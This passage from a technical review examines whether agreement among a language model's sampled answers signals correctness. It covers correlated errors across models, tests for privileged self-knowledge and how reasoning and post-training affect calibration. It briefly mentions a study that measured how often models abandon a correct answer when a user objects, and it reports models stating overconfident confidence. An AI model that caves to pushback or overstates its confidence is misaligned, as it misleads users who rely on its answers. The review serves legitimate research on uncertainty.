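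If the increase is real, the most likely explanation is that reasoning removes some kinds of error more than others. A model that checks its work can catch a dropped minus sign, and such slips differ from run to run. It is less likely to catch a misreading of the question that recurs in every run. The experiment does not test this explanation.

When errors are concentrated, a match between two runs is weaker evidence that their answer is correct. By the earlier formula, a match is evidence for an answer only if the success rate on the question is above c / (1 + c), where c is the collision index. Below that threshold, a match is evidence that the answer is wrong. Based on the 8B model's averages, reasoning raises the threshold from 0.39 to 0.44 on GPQA and from 0.12 to 0.21 on AIME.

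### Fewer questions that the spread of errors can decide

Reasoning also has an opposing effect. Suppose three of eight answers are right. The right answer wins the vote if the five wrong answers split 2, 2 and 1, but loses if all five are the same. If at least five answers are right, the right answer wins however the errors are spread, and if none are right, it can't win. The spread of errors therefore matters mainly when a question has some right answers but fewer than half.

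Althoubi counts the questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right. With reasoning, the average share of such questions fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the share fell in all ten comparisons. For the 8B model, it dropped from 79.8% to 17.0% on AIME but only from 47.0% to 33.9% on GPQA. Reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to outvote, but it also leaves far fewer questions on which most answers are wrong.

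It is unclear how much the concentration hurts accuracy on those questions. When only a minority of answers were right, the right answer still won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p = 0.10), partly because accurate models leave few such questions to study.

On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote of eight closed about a quarter of the gap to 100% accuracy, both with and without reasoning. The raw gains were 3.5 points without reasoning and only 1.1 points with it, which suggested that concentration had made voting a third as useful. Althoubi withdrew this result because the reasoning models had started much closer to 100%.

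### Comparing answers from different models

One remedy is to ask a different model, which may not settle on the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this idea into a label-free score. They calculate the average similarity in meaning among a model's own answers, s_own, and between its answers and those of a group of models, s_cross. Then

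self-disagreement = 1 − s_own,

cross-model gap = s_own − s_cross,

total uncertainty = 1 − s_cross.

Suppose a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to one another but only 0.40 to the group's answers. Its self-disagreement is 0.05, the gap between the two similarities is 0.55, and the total is 0.60. The model looks uncertain only when its answers are compared with the group's.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open-weight models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks. They calculated total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and self-disagreement from ten answers by one model, so both scores used ten samples. Averaged over the models, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC than self-disagreement on every task. The difference was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and 0.13 on translation from German.

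The cross-model gap was most useful where agreement fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, wrong answers had a significantly larger gap than right ones. The gap separated the two less well as self-disagreement rose. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the total raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

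The gains were small on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to valid answers that differ in content or style. On TruthfulQA, the gains may also be small because the models share the misconceptions. The researchers acknowledge that the method underestimates uncertainty when models have similar training data or biases.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper version in which the second model writes nothing. It reads the first model's answer, and the score is how improbable it finds the answer's tokens:

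exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t)),

where T is the number of tokens and p is the second model's probability for each one given the text before it. In their example, one model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives "1942" a low probability. Across 15 pairs of models on MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the score was not always better. On TriviaQA, when Qwen2.5-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers, it reached 0.77, while Llama's own token probabilities reached 0.89.

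The second model may help simply because it is more accurate. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers, with correctness labels, to detect self-consistent errors from the hidden states of both models. When Qwen2.5-72B processed answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination used only the larger model's states. A user with access to the larger model could ask it the question instead. However, Gorbett and Jana found no correlation on MMLU between the score's AUROC and the difference in accuracy between the two models, which suggests that a second model need not be much more accurate to be useful.

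### Wrong answers that different models share

Comparing answers with a second model doesn't reveal an error that both models make. Ding asked three Claude models, which reason internally before they answer, the same 48 GPQA questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7's answers had an agreement of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36% of those. High agreement on wrong answers therefore also occurs in newer reasoning models, although this test was small and Ding could not control the temperature.

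Ding then compared the Claude models' answers with gpt-4.1's on 46 questions. When a Claude model and gpt-4.1 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 6 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.7. If these matches came only from the models favouring certain letters, the expected rates would be 31%, 38% and 27%. The excess is statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

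Much larger datasets show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, models will become less useful for checking each other as they improve.

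Some shared errors, however, may be faults in the benchmark. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such faults make up a larger share of the measured errors of accurate models, which make fewer real errors.

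Newer models also fail together on open-ended questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 questions (5.2%). When Chen removed the answer options from 79 GPQA questions, every model tested was wrong on the same ten. With the options present, at least one model answered each question correctly, probably because some model in a large group will guess right. The models' wrong answers may have differed, so these figures are an upper limit on how often the whole group would agree on one wrong answer. Two or three models will agree on a wrong answer more often than a group of 67.

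Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study two models that judge whether the same claims are true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

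Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model improves to accept only 15% of false claims, it falls to 6.8%.

The measured effect was similarly small. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open-weight models and used trained classifiers to read each model's verdicts from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). True-or-false claims are the hardest case for this remedy because two wrong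 verdicts on the same claim are always identical. Two mistaken models can more easily disagree on open-ended questions.

Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, each has made an error, whichever claim is true. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error. When the models gave their verdicts as text, the method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both accepted, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so without labels their answers looked the same as agreement on the truth.

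## The case that predicting correctness takes no self-knowledge

Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an observer can predict many of one model's errors without running it, using each question's topic and how other models do on it. Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question might therefore predict correctness only because hard questions make every model's answers vary more, whether or not the model has self-knowledge.

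### Three claims about self-knowledge

The statement "the model knows when it is wrong" can mean that an observer can predict the model's errors from its behaviour. It can also mean that the model's internal states contain information about its errors, or that the model can use this information, for example by reporting lower confidence or asking for help.

Agreement among a model's answers supports only the claim that an observer can predict whether the model is correct. A researcher runs the model ten times and counts the matching answers, but no single run has access to the other nine. Similarly, a person can find out that a coin is biased by counting enough tosses, even though the coin has no self-knowledge.

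A model can also contain information that its reports don't reflect. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a classifier trained on a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the model's own judgment of whether its answers were true scored 0.74. The classifier's training may account for some of the difference.

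*Nudgeability* (2026) tests whether reasoning models act on such information by letting them hand problems to a tool. In 17 of 18 experiments with open-weight models, the models used the tool more often on problems they would otherwise have got wrong than on those they would have got right, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Even with a free tool that was always right, the models answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves, depending mainly on the task.

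Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own correctness that an outside observer could not infer equally well from the question. The comparison is necessary because a model's accurate report about itself may rely only on evidence the observer can also see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that reports its own sampling temperature. A different model that reads the same prompt and output can infer the temperature just as accurately, so the first model could have made its report from the text alone.

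### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two early measures of self-knowledge. P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when it is shown a question and one of its own answers and asked whether the answer is true or false. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it has answered.

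P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct, is a judgment about the world. Any model that knows whether Thomas Jefferson was the third president of the United States can judge that answer, whichever model wrote it. Models judged short answers better when they also saw five of their own sampled answers, so a single judgment missed some of the information that repeated sampling revealed.

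P(IK) is a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, and Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to produce it with correctness labels. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they included the question in the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of completing stories.

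*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tests whether P(IK), a model's predicted probability that it can answer a question correctly, might only reflect how hard the question is for any model. The test used two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, each trained to predict its own correctness. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's average was therefore higher on the questions that only it got right, by 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B.

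That result does not establish privileged knowledge, because each predictor had also learned from its own model's record. Kadavath and colleagues also ran a better test, which keeps the record fixed and changes which model learns from it. Model B learned to predict A's successes as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.846.

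### Models that predict each other's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, ran the same kind of test on newer models. They had Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answer MMLU questions in free text, graded the responses against the known correct answers, and trained each model to predict both its own correctness and the other's. When the predictor saw only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

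These two percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always predicted "right" would do about as well. Measured by AUROC, that predictor would score at chance. The table gives the AUROC of question-only predictions for three pairs of models that Xiao and colleagues tested, along with the earlier pair.

| Pair | Model whose correctness is predicted | AUROC when it predicts itself | AUROC when the other model predicts it |
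|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, trivia | A | 0.863 | 0.863 |
| | B | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Llama3.1-8B | 0.728 | 0.703 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.719 | 0.751 |

If one model in a pair is the better predictor, it will beat the other on both targets. Averaging the two differences within a pair cancels this effect and leaves the advantage a model has in predicting itself. That advantage is positive in all four pairs, at 0.013, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small could be noise, because Qwen2.5-7B's prediction of itself appears twice in the table and differs by 0.011 between the two runs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information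 about their own correctness.

When the predictors also saw the answers, knowing the subject mattered more than being the model that wrote them. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with 0.788. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right, so it can recognize more of Llama's mistakes. The pattern also appeared without any training, when five smaller models judged one another. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers, including its own, but it judged its own less well (0.794) than those of the other four (0.819 to 0.844).

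Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's answers. It predicted Qwen3-8B's own errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a predictor trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers. On Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained specifically for that model.

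The combined predictor learned from eight times as many graded answers as each separate predictor, which may explain part of its lead. It could also compare each answer with what Qwen3-8B had learned about the subject. In a version that received only the question and the chosen option, hiding the name of the answering model lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847, so most of the predictor's success did not depend on being told which model had answered.

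### Questions on which models differ

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that testing on all questions can hide privileged knowledge. Suppose Llama's internal states indicate whether Llama can recall a fact, and Gemma's do the same for Gemma. If both models usually know the same facts, Gemma's states will predict Llama's successes well, and Llama's states will appear to contain no privileged knowledge.

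They tested this with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. Each probe read the state at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer, and predicted whether a target model's answer would be right. The targets were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. With all questions included, probes on a model's own states did no better than probes on another model's states, apart from a small lead for Gemma on facts. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

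Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at disagreement subsets, the questions that only one of the two models gets right. They trained the probes on all questions and tested them on these subsets, since training on the subsets alone could give misleading results. Suppose Llama and Gemma disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, so that Llama is right on those 200 exactly when Gemma is wrong. A probe trained only on the 200 could predict from Gemma's states whether Gemma will succeed and then reverse the prediction, which would make Gemma's states appear to contain information about Llama.

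On the factual subsets, probes on a model's own states beat the best probe on another model's states in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The gain was about 5% of the distance between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. In a second run, which added a 32-billion-parameter model as a possible rival, the raw AUROC gains for the three smaller models were only 0.015 to 0.034. Those figures imply that the own-state probes scored between about 0.50 and 0.57 on these questions, which is close to guessing. Using the best layer instead of the average over layers raised the gains to between 0.03 and 0.08.

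Even these small gains may overstate what a model's own states contain. Over all questions, a sign in Gemma's states that Gemma will succeed also predicts that Llama will, and the rival probe learns to use it to predict Llama's success. In the disagreement subset, any sign that correctly predicts Gemma's success is wrong about Llama's. Selecting these questions therefore lowers the rival probe's score, even if Llama's states hold no private information. Ashuach and colleagues take the sharp drop in the rival probes' scores on these subsets as evidence of privileged knowledge, but selection alone could produce some of that drop. The result still requires model-specific information in at least some of the models, since otherwise the rival probes would have no misleading signal to pick up.

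On mathematics problems, a model's own states gave no advantage even in the disagreement subsets. This may be because the structure of a problem makes it hard for every model, while recall of a fact depends on what a particular model stored during training. However, the probes read the states before the model began its solution, so the experiment can't rule out private information that appears during reasoning. For example, an error in the tenth line of a derivation may not be detectable from the states at the end of the question.

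### Evidence from introspection

The main opposing evidence comes from work on whether models can introspect. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict properties of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) recounts that the first model predicted its own responses better than the second model predicted them, and that Binder and colleagues concluded the first model had privileged access to its own behaviour.

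*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* reports that the advantage appeared only on simple tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using claims about how each model behaves, and found that the second model did as well as the first.

Song and colleagues also object that two models may differ in ways that have nothing to do with introspection. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its reports may fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to its own workings. The fairest comparison is therefore with a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random initialization.

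Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models on pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, which made one sentence grammatical and the other ungrammatical. They measured which sentence each model found more probable, then asked the model which was better English. The more alike two models were, the better one model's stated judgments predicted the other's probabilities. After controlling for similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage when a model's judgments were used to predict its own probabilities.

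Other results favour privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaces a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in a different family that gave the same answer. In every family tested, including Gemma 3, which writes no reasoning trace, the model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its other behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also reports privileged access in frontier models, on a benchmark designed to separate it from inference by an outsider. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, but attributes this to a model's access to its own learned concepts rather than awareness of its own processing.

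None of this shows that models have privileged knowledge of their errors. A model could predict the second character of its answer perfectly and still be unable to predict whether the answer is right.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The study covered nine evaluations and twelve models or settings, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.24 on average. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were no worse, at 0.28.

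The average of other models' predictions about themselves had an even higher correlation, 0.35, though averaging gives it some advantage by removing noise. Without averaging, a model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Reasoning improved self-predictions for two of the three frontier models that Blandfort and Pawar tested with and without it, but it improved predictions about AI agents in general by a similar amount.

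The study concerns rates of behaviour, not single answers. In the evaluation closest to correctness, models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to one model. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could therefore hardly have beaten a good general forecast on that evaluation.

### The control that a sampling study would need

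Most of these correctness tests used trained predictors on ordinary chat models, and many predicted correctness before the model answered. They don't establish whether agreement among a reasoning model's sampled answers contains information specific to that model. Sampling might reveal information that a probe misses, and a long reasoning trace might create information that wasn't there at the end of the question.

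A direct test would take two reasoning models of similar accuracy, A and B, and sample both several times on every question. It would then compare three predictors of whether A's majority answer is right:

- the agreement among A's answers
- the agreement among B's answers to the same question
- a question-only predictor, which sees the text of the question and has learned from A's marked answers to other questions.

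Suppose agreement among model A's answers predicts A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.80, and agreement among model B's answers predicts A's correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. Chance is 0.50, so another model could have supplied 0.26 of A's 0.30 gain over chance. Using both signals to predict B's correctness would show whether the remaining 0.04 comes from A predicting itself or from A's agreement being the better signal for both models.

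The question-only predictor is needed because B's agreement may miss obvious clues in the question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a predictor can, for example, learn to predict a correct answer whenever a question offers only two choices. Such clues can account for much of a predictor's performance. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced factual questions to their names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over chance. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a model's hidden states added only about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that already included features of the question.

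The final step would be to combine the question-only predictor with B's agreement, then measure how much adding A's agreement improves predictions on held-out questions. This test uses all the questions, so it avoids the selection problem in the disagreement subsets. A clear improvement would show that A's answers contain information specific to A. Showing that A can use that information would require testing A's own reports or choices in a single run.

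Agreement among B's answers is different from B's agreement with A. If A dates a treaty to 1912 in all ten runs and B dates it to 1915 in all ten, B's answers agree perfectly with one another but never match A's. The agreement among B's answers indicates whether models settle on one answer to the question. The cross-model scores in the previous section measure the mismatch with A's answer.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared a model's own samples with other models' answers as predictors of its correctness on 500 MMLU questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, agreement among 100 of its own samples predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.653. The AUROC was 0.774, with about 1/22 of the compute, when the predictor was the share of two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-22B, whose single answers matched Qwen's. The choice of large models mattered, because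 all possible pairs of other models averaged 0.671, which was not significantly better than Qwen's own samples. For Phi-3-mini, the two larger models gave no gain, scoring 0.801 against 0.809 for its own samples.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter definition of introspection, under which a model's self-report must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. If this standard applied to agreement, Qwen's 100 samples in Ali's comparison would fail it, because two other models gave a better prediction with far less computation. Phi-3-mini's samples would fail only if an outsider could match their reliability with no more computation, and the two larger models fell just short of matching it.

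## Does reasoning improve or damage calibration?

A confidence score can be useful if it matches how often the model is right, whether or not it reflects self-knowledge. Studies seem to disagree about how reasoning affects that match. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning step by step can break a model's calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that reasoning models are typically overconfident and that deeper reasoning makes them more so.

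The findings conflict partly because the teams measure confidence differently. Nakkiran and colleagues measure agreement among sampled answers, while the other two teams ask the model how confident it is. If a model gives the same answer in all ten runs, rates its confidence at 60% and is right 80% of the time on such questions, it is overconfident when judged by agreement (100%) but underconfident when judged by its own rating.

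The studies also differ in whether they report calibration, discrimination or both, and reasoning can improve one while harming the other. Some compare a reasoning model against a separate model without reasoning training, others against the same weights with reasoning switched off, and others against the same model with a smaller reasoning budget.

### Why pretraining should lead to calibrated answers

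A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This loss has no term for confidence in an answer, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration emerges anyway, because a miscalibrated base model could lower its loss by a simple adjustment.

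Take a group of questions on which the model's top answer has a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Suppose the model multiplied the probability of every wording of that answer by e^τ, then rescaled all its probabilities to add up to 1. Its average loss on these questions would change by

log(0.7e^τ + 0.3) − 0.6τ.

At τ = 0 the slope of this curve is 0.7 − 0.6, which is confidence minus accuracy. If these differ, a small step in the right direction lowers the loss. The best step here makes e^τ about 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and cuts the loss by about 0.023 per question. The curve has only one lowest point, so if the slope at τ = 0 is zero, no adjustment of this kind will help. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss, and nearly calibrated exactly when such adjustments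 would lower it very little.

Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining has already taught a base model any adjustment that is simple to learn. They cite a theorem that supports a weaker version of this assumption. It is fairly mild, because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible, but nobody has proved it for real language models. It also has to hold on the test questions, not just on average over the pretraining text. They would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, where the questions target common misconceptions.

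It remains to show that the adjustment is simple to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" a less likely answer it must change the probability of its very first token. The adjusted probability of each possible next token is proportional to

p · (1 − g + g·e^τ),

where p is the token's original probability and g is the chance that the model will end up at its top answer if it writes that token. With e^τ at 0.64, a token that always leads to Paris has its probability multiplied by 0.64, a token that never does keeps its weight, and a token that leads there half the time has its probability multiplied by 0.82. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this correction if the values of g are available. The proof shows that the correction is easy to represent. That training will find it remains a conjecture.

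These steps suggest that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This prediction does not require identifying the right answer, so researchers can test for the ability without correctness labels.

### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, may break this calibration if it uses a different loss. Reasoning may also break it, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. In both cases the theory no longer predicts calibration, but doesn't rule it out.

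Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. The models answered in a short phrase, in a full sentence or step by step. Base models that gave a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration error showed no relation to accuracy, so agreement among a weak model's answers can be as trustworthy, on average, as agreement among a strong model's.

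Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The closest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained further on example responses with the same kind of loss as the base model, and a version also trained with DPO, which learns from people's or models' preferences between pairs of responses. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models, and DPO does not reward right answers as reasoning training does.

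Base models that were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned step by step, because the majority answer was nearly always right but appeared in only a modest share of the samples. The theory had predicted a loss of calibration but not its direction. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on competition problems, so reasoning does not always shift agreement among samples in the same direction.

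In the most direct test of the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to each model to predict the distribution of the model's final answers straight from the question, without the working even when the model answered step by step. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 with all three styles of answer on GSM8K. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model tended to be well calibrated. This supports the proposed condition, but there are only 15 combinations of size and style, all on one dataset, and the five step-by-step cases could produce much of the correlation on their own.

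### Post-training and the chat format

Reasoning models also go through post-training, so harm from post-training can look like harm from reasoning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect of post-training on calibration in six open-weight models that answered without reasoning. They used the probabilities of the option letters on MMLU questions as confidence scores. The average ECE over all the options was 0.062 for the base versions and 0.193 for the post-trained ones. It rose to 0.220 when the post-trained versions used the chat template, which divides a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's.

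On average, post-training added more to the ECE than the template did, though the proportions varied considerably between models. In Gemma 3 4B, post-training added 0.322 and the template 0.038. In the two Llama 3.1 models, the template added about as much as post-training did.

The researchers also placed the same answer in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and then asked the model how confident it was in the answer. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Putting the answer in the user's turn lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26.

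Some of that improvement comes from the design. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. Most of the answers in the assistant's turn were also ones the model would not have chosen. Still, the experiment shows that the format alone can change a model's confidence. This matters for reasoning models because they normally state their confidence in an answer from their own turn.

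### Verbalized confidence with and without reasoning

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models of about the same size (32 billion parameters). Each model answered trivia and harder multiple-choice questions, then placed its confidence in one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the top two bands. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base, used a wider range of bands but rarely reported confidence below 55%.

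One of the pairs is a single model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. In the main results, its figures with reasoning on are identical to those for another model, QwQ, probably because of a copying error. Two further experiments avoid this problem by prompting Qwen3 to give its confidence as a phrase alone or as a plain number.

| Questions | Form of confidence | ECE, reasoning off | ECE, reasoning on | AUROC, reasoning off | AUROC, reasoning on |
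|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Phrase | 0.169 | 0.079 | 0.673 | 0.778 |
| TriviaQA | Number | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.739 | 0.808 |
| NonambigQA | Phrase | 0.370 | 0.246 | 0.600 | 0.710 |
| NonambigQA | Number | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

Reasoning improved the ranking in all four rows and the calibration in three. Accuracy rose by at most 3.5 points, so better answers explain little of the change. In the last row, the model's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better, but its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed the same, so ECE alone would not show the improvement.

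Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the reasoning helps by having GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill's traces, then asking R1-Distill for an answer and a confidence based on the edited version. These are the results on TriviaQA.

| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
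| Only steps that support the final answer | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the hedges made the model overconfident, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. It almost always reported either 95% or 65% confidence, and its 95% answers were generally right. The same happened on NonambigQA. Hedges therefore seem to help the model set its overall level of confidence more than they help it spot errors. GPT-4.1 may also have added some of its own knowledge when it edited the text.

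Removing the alternatives and reversals from the reasoning trace damaged calibration most. This would be expected if the model uses its own trace as evidence, because a trace with no rival answers contains evidence only for the answer that remains.

Reasoning training isn't necessary for these gains. Yoon and colleagues showed three ordinary models a few of R1-Distill's traces as examples, and the models imitated the style. On TriviaQA, GLM-4-32B's ECE fell from 0.084 under the standard prompt to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.675 to 0.796. Both measures also improved in the other two models.

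A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model and still be poorly calibrated. In the reasoning models that Zollo and colleagues tested, verbalized confidence had about three times the calibration error of confidence estimated from agreement across 100 samples.

### Longer reasoning and harder questions

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks but did not compare them with ordinary models. The reasoning models often stated a confidence above 85% when they were wrong, and their calibration was good on easy benchmarks and poor on hard ones. Confidence that hardly changes will produce this pattern by itself. For example, a model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.05 on a benchmark where it is right 95% of the time and 0.50 on one where it is right 40% of the time.

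Mei and colleagues base their conclusion about deeper reasoning on two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, each run at three levels of effort. On average, more effort actually improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from the lowest level to the highest, and ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must also have risen by about five points. On SimpleQA, where more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. Mei and colleagues also report that deeper reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers. They suggest that long reasoning narrows the model's choices towards its most likely path, but they did not test this.

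Difficulty has a similar effect when researchers don't vary the amount of reasoning. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88%, while accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, and the simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

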